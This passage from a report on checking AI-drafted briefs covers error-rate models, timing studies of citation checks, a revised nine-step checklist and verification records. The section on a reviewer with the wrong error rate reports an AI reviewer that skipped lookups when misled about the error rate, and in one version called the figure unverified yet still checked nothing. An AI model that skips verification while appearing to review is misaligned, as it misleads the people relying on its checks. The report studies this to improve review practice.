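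Suppose instead that one draft in ten contains an error. The best length for the check is then about 12 minutes, after which 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. The same share would remain if twice as many drafts had contained errors at the start, because the reader would check for longer before another minute stopped being worthwhile. Lijo concludes that a more accurate model mainly saves time, until it is accurate enough to need no checking. Making errors quicker to find also improves quality. If source files and page numbers cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of drafts with an undetected error falls to 0.42%.

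An office could also apply the formula to a single claim, although Lijo does not. With the same κ and *R* and the medical error rate of 16.9%, checking a claim is worthwhile if an error in it would later waste more than about 40 minutes. An error in a figure behind the main recommendation would easily waste that much time, but an error in a passing remark about the history of job centres may not.

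The numbers in Lijo's example are illustrative rather than measured. His model also assumes that a draft has at most one important error, that every repair is sound and that there are no false alarms. A brief with 25 wrong claims violates the first assumption. The detection formula fits open-ended rereading for errors better than it fits working through a finite list, such as 60 references.

An office can't know that its error rate is below the threshold without checking. Lijo calculates, using a method close to the rule of three, that it would need 352 fully checked drafts in a row with no errors. Underestimating the error rate also wastes more time than overestimating it. In his example, a reader who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses about 33 minutes per draft, including the later effects of missed errors, while a reader who thinks they are ten times more common loses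 about seven.

### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo measured how misplaced trust affected his AI reviewer on 40 company briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it always looked something up and no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

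A third version kept the same false rate but added an instruction for the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then looked nothing up. Wrong figures got through in 17.5% of the briefs.

Lijo writes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. His instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. With those values, checking all nine lines saves time on average only if the error rate is above 4.5%, so a reviewer who was told the rate was 3% had a reason not to check. People are seldom given an error rate or time values like these. They may check out of habit, or skip a check they know they should do.

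It still makes sense for a checklist to state how many items the reviewer must check, so that how much gets checked does not depend on how reliable the reviewer thinks the drafting tool is.

### How long the checks take

Few studies have timed people checking citations or claims. The figures below are total hours divided by the number of items, except those from Niwa and Hirsch and their colleagues, who report averages.

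*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of timings. Three professional annotators each checked 1,952 claims from AI answers in Japanese, which took 294 hours in total, or about three minutes a claim. They received up to ten web pages for each claim and recorded the address and passage they relied on. The researchers excluded PDF files because long documents would take too long, so a brief that cites long reports will probably need more than three minutes a claim.

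In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), experts spent more than 400 hours checking 944 claims from AI research reports. The total is high partly because they compared claims with the wider literature as well as the cited sources, and revisited disputed claims in three further rounds.

A third set of timings comes from review articles about bones that researchers drafted with ChatGPT in 2023. The teams logged their hours with a time-tracking app, as Kacena, Plotkin and Fehrenbacher (2024) explain in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Scientific Review Articles*. The model chose the references for some drafts, and the team supplied them for others. Margetts, Karnik and colleagues (2024) report the hours for an article on Alzheimer's disease in *Use of AI Language Engine ChatGPT 4.0 to Write a Scientific Review*, and Nazzal, Morris and colleagues (2024) report them for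 an article on fractures in *Using AI to Write a Review Article*.

| Study | What people checked | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|
| Nazzal and colleagues | Citations to supplied sources | 2.5 |
| Niwa and colleagues | Claims, with likely web pages supplied | 3 |
| Margetts and colleagues | References to supplied sources | 6 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences, compared with an agent's notes | 10 |
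| Margetts and colleagues | References chosen by ChatGPT | 12 |
| Huang and colleagues | Claims, over four rounds | 25 |
| Nazzal and colleagues | References chosen by ChatGPT | 30 |

In both articles, references that ChatGPT had chosen took longer to check than those the team had supplied. Some of the extra time was probably spent fixing them, because Kacena and colleagues write that the authors replaced bad citations as they checked. Nazzal's team removed 43 of the 55 references ChatGPT had chosen, because six did not exist and 37 were real works that did not match the sentences citing them.

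The same happened with a third article, on COVID-19. *The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article* reports 11 hours of fact-checking for the draft with supplied sources and 28.36 hours for the other draft, which the team then abandoned. An office can therefore reduce checking time by having the writer choose and read the sources before drafting. However, the comparison covers only three topics and involved an old model and authors with differing experience.

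Software is much faster. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a partly automated support check that took a median of 634 seconds per paper, or roughly ten seconds per claim, given that the median paper had about 60 claims. But the check attributed claims to references correctly only 86% of the time, and a person still has to review the results.

Some reviewers would not have time for all this checking. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* argues that one person cannot realistically compare fifty or more citations with their sources, because journals often allow only ten days to two weeks for an unpaid review. At three minutes each, the brief's 150 claims would take seven and a half hours to check. *A billion-dollar donation* estimates that a whole peer review takes six hours on average, based on surveys in which reviewers reported between five and eight and a half. An office that pays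 for its reviews can choose to pay for more hours.

### The revised checklist

The quicker checks come first so that nobody spends hours on a draft that should already have been returned. The numbers are for the 40-page brief.

| Step | Error it targets | Coverage | Who does it | Evidence kept | Send the draft back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proofread and format, freeze the text, and collect the sources | Slips, and errors that enter during formatting | Whole draft | Drafter | Numbered version, source files, and a note of each task done with AI | A source is missing without explanation |
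| 2. Re-add tables, compare repeated figures and confirm the sections | Wrong totals, contradictions, missing sections | Whole draft | Software, then second reader | Recalculated tables and list of mismatches | A wrong figure changes a conclusion, or a section is missing |
| 3. Existence check | Fabricated and hybrid citations, links to the wrong work | All 60 references | Software, then second reader | Matching record or title page | Nobody can find a work, even after asking the drafter |
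| 4. Mark uncited claims | Claims with no source | Every sentence | Second reader | Marked copy with the drafter's answers | An uncited number, date, ranking, trend or cause remains |
| 5. Support check on a sample | Unsupported claims and misstatements | Ten random claims | Second reader | Source passage, page and result | Two or more claims fail |
| 6. Wider support check | The same, and invented quotations | AI model: all 150 claims. Second reader: doubtful claims, those behind the main recommendation, and 20 random claims from the rest | AI model, then second reader | The same, with the model's name and instructions | A claim behind the main recommendation fails |
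| 7. Look for listed facts | Omissions | About 50 facts from the five main works, and the questions in the commissioning letter | Someone who has not read the draft writes the list; second reader looks for the facts | List showing where each fact appears | A fact that might change the decision is missing |
| 8. Expert review | Mistakes in reasoning, missing works | Whole draft | Subject expert | Written comments | A mistake changes a conclusion |
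| 9. Compare the final version with the checked one, then sign | Changes made after the checks | Every change | Second reader, then whoever signs | Comparison and signed record | Nobody has checked a change |

The revised checklist keeps most of the old items. Proofreading and formatting come first because they can introduce errors, as they apparently did at Deloitte, and the source checks should cover those errors too. The checks on sums and sections are quick and still find errors that a source check would miss. The expert review also stays, since a comparison with the sources won't reveal that an analyst forgot about inflation. Checking only that references follow the house format, or that links open, no longer counts as a check of the sources.

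Automated drafting systems use similar rules to send work back. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a program that writes short fact-checking articles and sends an article for revision if it has fewer than three citations, fewer than two different sources, or any substantial factual sentence without a citation. The first two rules suit articles of 250 to 450 words and would be too lenient for a 40-page brief, but the third works at any length.

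One nonexistent work is enough to send the draft back, because it suggests that the drafter cited something without opening it.

If two claims in a sample of ten fail, the drafter has to go through all 150 claims, not just correct those two. The second reader then draws a new random sample, since the original ten will have had extra attention.

If a single claim fails in step 5, the drafter corrects it and the review continues without the draft being sent back. The second reader can also treat a misspelt author's name in step 3 as an ordinary correction.

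### What the checklist would cost

The times below are for one pass through the brief. Any time without a source in the table is an assumption that an office should replace with its own figure.

| Work | Calculation | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect source files | 60 sources × 2 minutes | 2 | Assumption |
| Sums, repeated figures and sections | | 2 | Assumption |
| Look up references by hand | 60 references × 3 minutes | 3 | Assumption |
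| Mark uncited claims | 40 pages × 3 minutes | 2 | Assumption |
| Support check on the sample | 10 claims × 6 minutes | 1 | Time from Margetts and colleagues, for supplied sources |
| Wider support check | 70 claims × 6 minutes | 7 | Same time; number of claims is an assumption |
| List the facts and look for them | 50 facts × 3 minutes | 2.5 | Assumption |
| Expert review | | 6 | Peer reviewers' own estimates |
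| Compare versions and sign | | 1 | Assumption |
| Total | | 26.5 | |

The 70 claims are the 30 that the AI model marks as doubtful, 20 that support the main recommendation, and 20 chosen at random from the rest. An inherited checklist would already include the sums and the expert review, which take eight hours, so the revised checklist adds 18.5 hours. The table leaves out the AI model's running time and proofreading, which both checklists need.

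The time needed for the support check is the most uncertain part of the total. At 2.5 minutes a claim, the whole review would take about 22 hours, and at ten minutes, about 32. If the second reader checked all 150 claims at six minutes each, it would take 33.5 hours. That extra day's work would remove the risk of missing errors in the group of 100 claims that is only sampled, where up to 12 could be wrong even if all 20 randomly chosen claims turn out to be sound.

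Whether 18.5 hours is too much depends on how much harm an error would do. Using Lijo's illustrative figure of ten hours lost for each error that gets out, the additional work saves at least as much time as it takes if it removes two errors, ignoring the time to repair them. The Australian department and Deloitte probably spent far longer than that on letters, corrections and a second review.

AI drafting may still save time overall. The article by Margetts and colleagues took 35.63 hours when ChatGPT chose the references, including 8.35 hours of fact-checking, and 78.03 hours when people wrote it. But the author of the AI draft was more experienced than the medical students who wrote the first draft of the human version. On COVID-19, the AI draft with supplied sources took longer than the article people wrote (219.09 hours compared with 114.66), mostly because of editing.

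### A signature and a verification record

A tick or signature on a checklist shows that someone claims to have done a check. A verification record shows the source passage they consulted for each claim, who compared the two and the result, so another person can repeat the comparison. These entries are for the invented evaluation of text reminders:

| Claim in the brief | Passage in the source | Compared by | Result |
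|---|---|---|---|
| Page 12: jobseekers missed 6% fewer appointments | Page 4: "fell from 24% before the reminders to 18% after" | Reader A, 14 May | Fail: the fall was six percentage points, or 25% |
| Page 12: the evaluation found that reminders had probably saved staff time | Page 4: "The centres' managers told us […] but we did not measure this" | Reader A, 14 May | Fail: this was the managers' opinion |
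| Page 13: four rural centres took part | Page 4: "four rural job centres" | Reader A, 14 May | Pass |

With a record like this, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell could have opened five sources at random before filing and looked for the copied passages in them.

Niwa and colleagues show that a second person can use such a record. Two more annotators independently judged 50 claims from the passages the first group had recorded, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. This doesn't show that the first group chose the right passages, because the two new annotators used the same ones. Anyone inspecting a record should therefore open some of the sources and read around the copied passage.

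Huang's experiment suggests that a written reason also helps. PhD-level specialists working alone correctly judged 60.8% of a set of claims whose answers the researchers already knew. They judged 90.9% correctly after three more rounds, in which they compared AI agents' verdicts and reasons with the existing ones. Better records can't explain the whole gain, because the specialists saw some of the same claims several times and the agents improved between rounds. But wrong agents seldom misled people who were initially right, perhaps because those people had already made their own judgement.

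Some drafting systems build the record as they write. In *ScientistOne* (2026), the writing model must attach each claim to evidence, such as a line in the experiment's log or a citation, or mark it as unsourced. A checking program removes the unsourced claims and logs a code for each one. For citations, though, the program compares the claim only with the abstract of the cited work, so the record can look complete even when the check was weak. An office's own record should state whether the reader opened the full source.

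The record should also list the claims that no person checked. If the second reader checks 80 of the 150 claims and the AI model alone checks the other 70, the person who signs should be able to see which 70 those are.

People can fill in a record carelessly, or have a chatbot do it. A text search will catch an invented passage, but not a real passage with the wrong verdict beside it, so whoever signs still has to read some of the entries.

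### No direct comparison yet

A search of arXiv found no trial comparing an inherited checklist with a revised one on AI drafts. The search did not cover medical databases or the wider web, so one may exist. The case for the revised checklist therefore rests on separate tests of its parts, which did not measure how many errors reviewers would find if they had to do all nine steps one after another.

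A trial could randomly assign reviewers to the inherited or the revised checklist, give both groups the same AI drafts, and count the errors found, false alarms and hours spent. The drafts should contain natural errors as well as planted ones. The trial would also need a third group that used the inherited checklist but had as much time as the revised one takes. Otherwise the revised checklist might do better only because its reviewers had an extra 18 hours.
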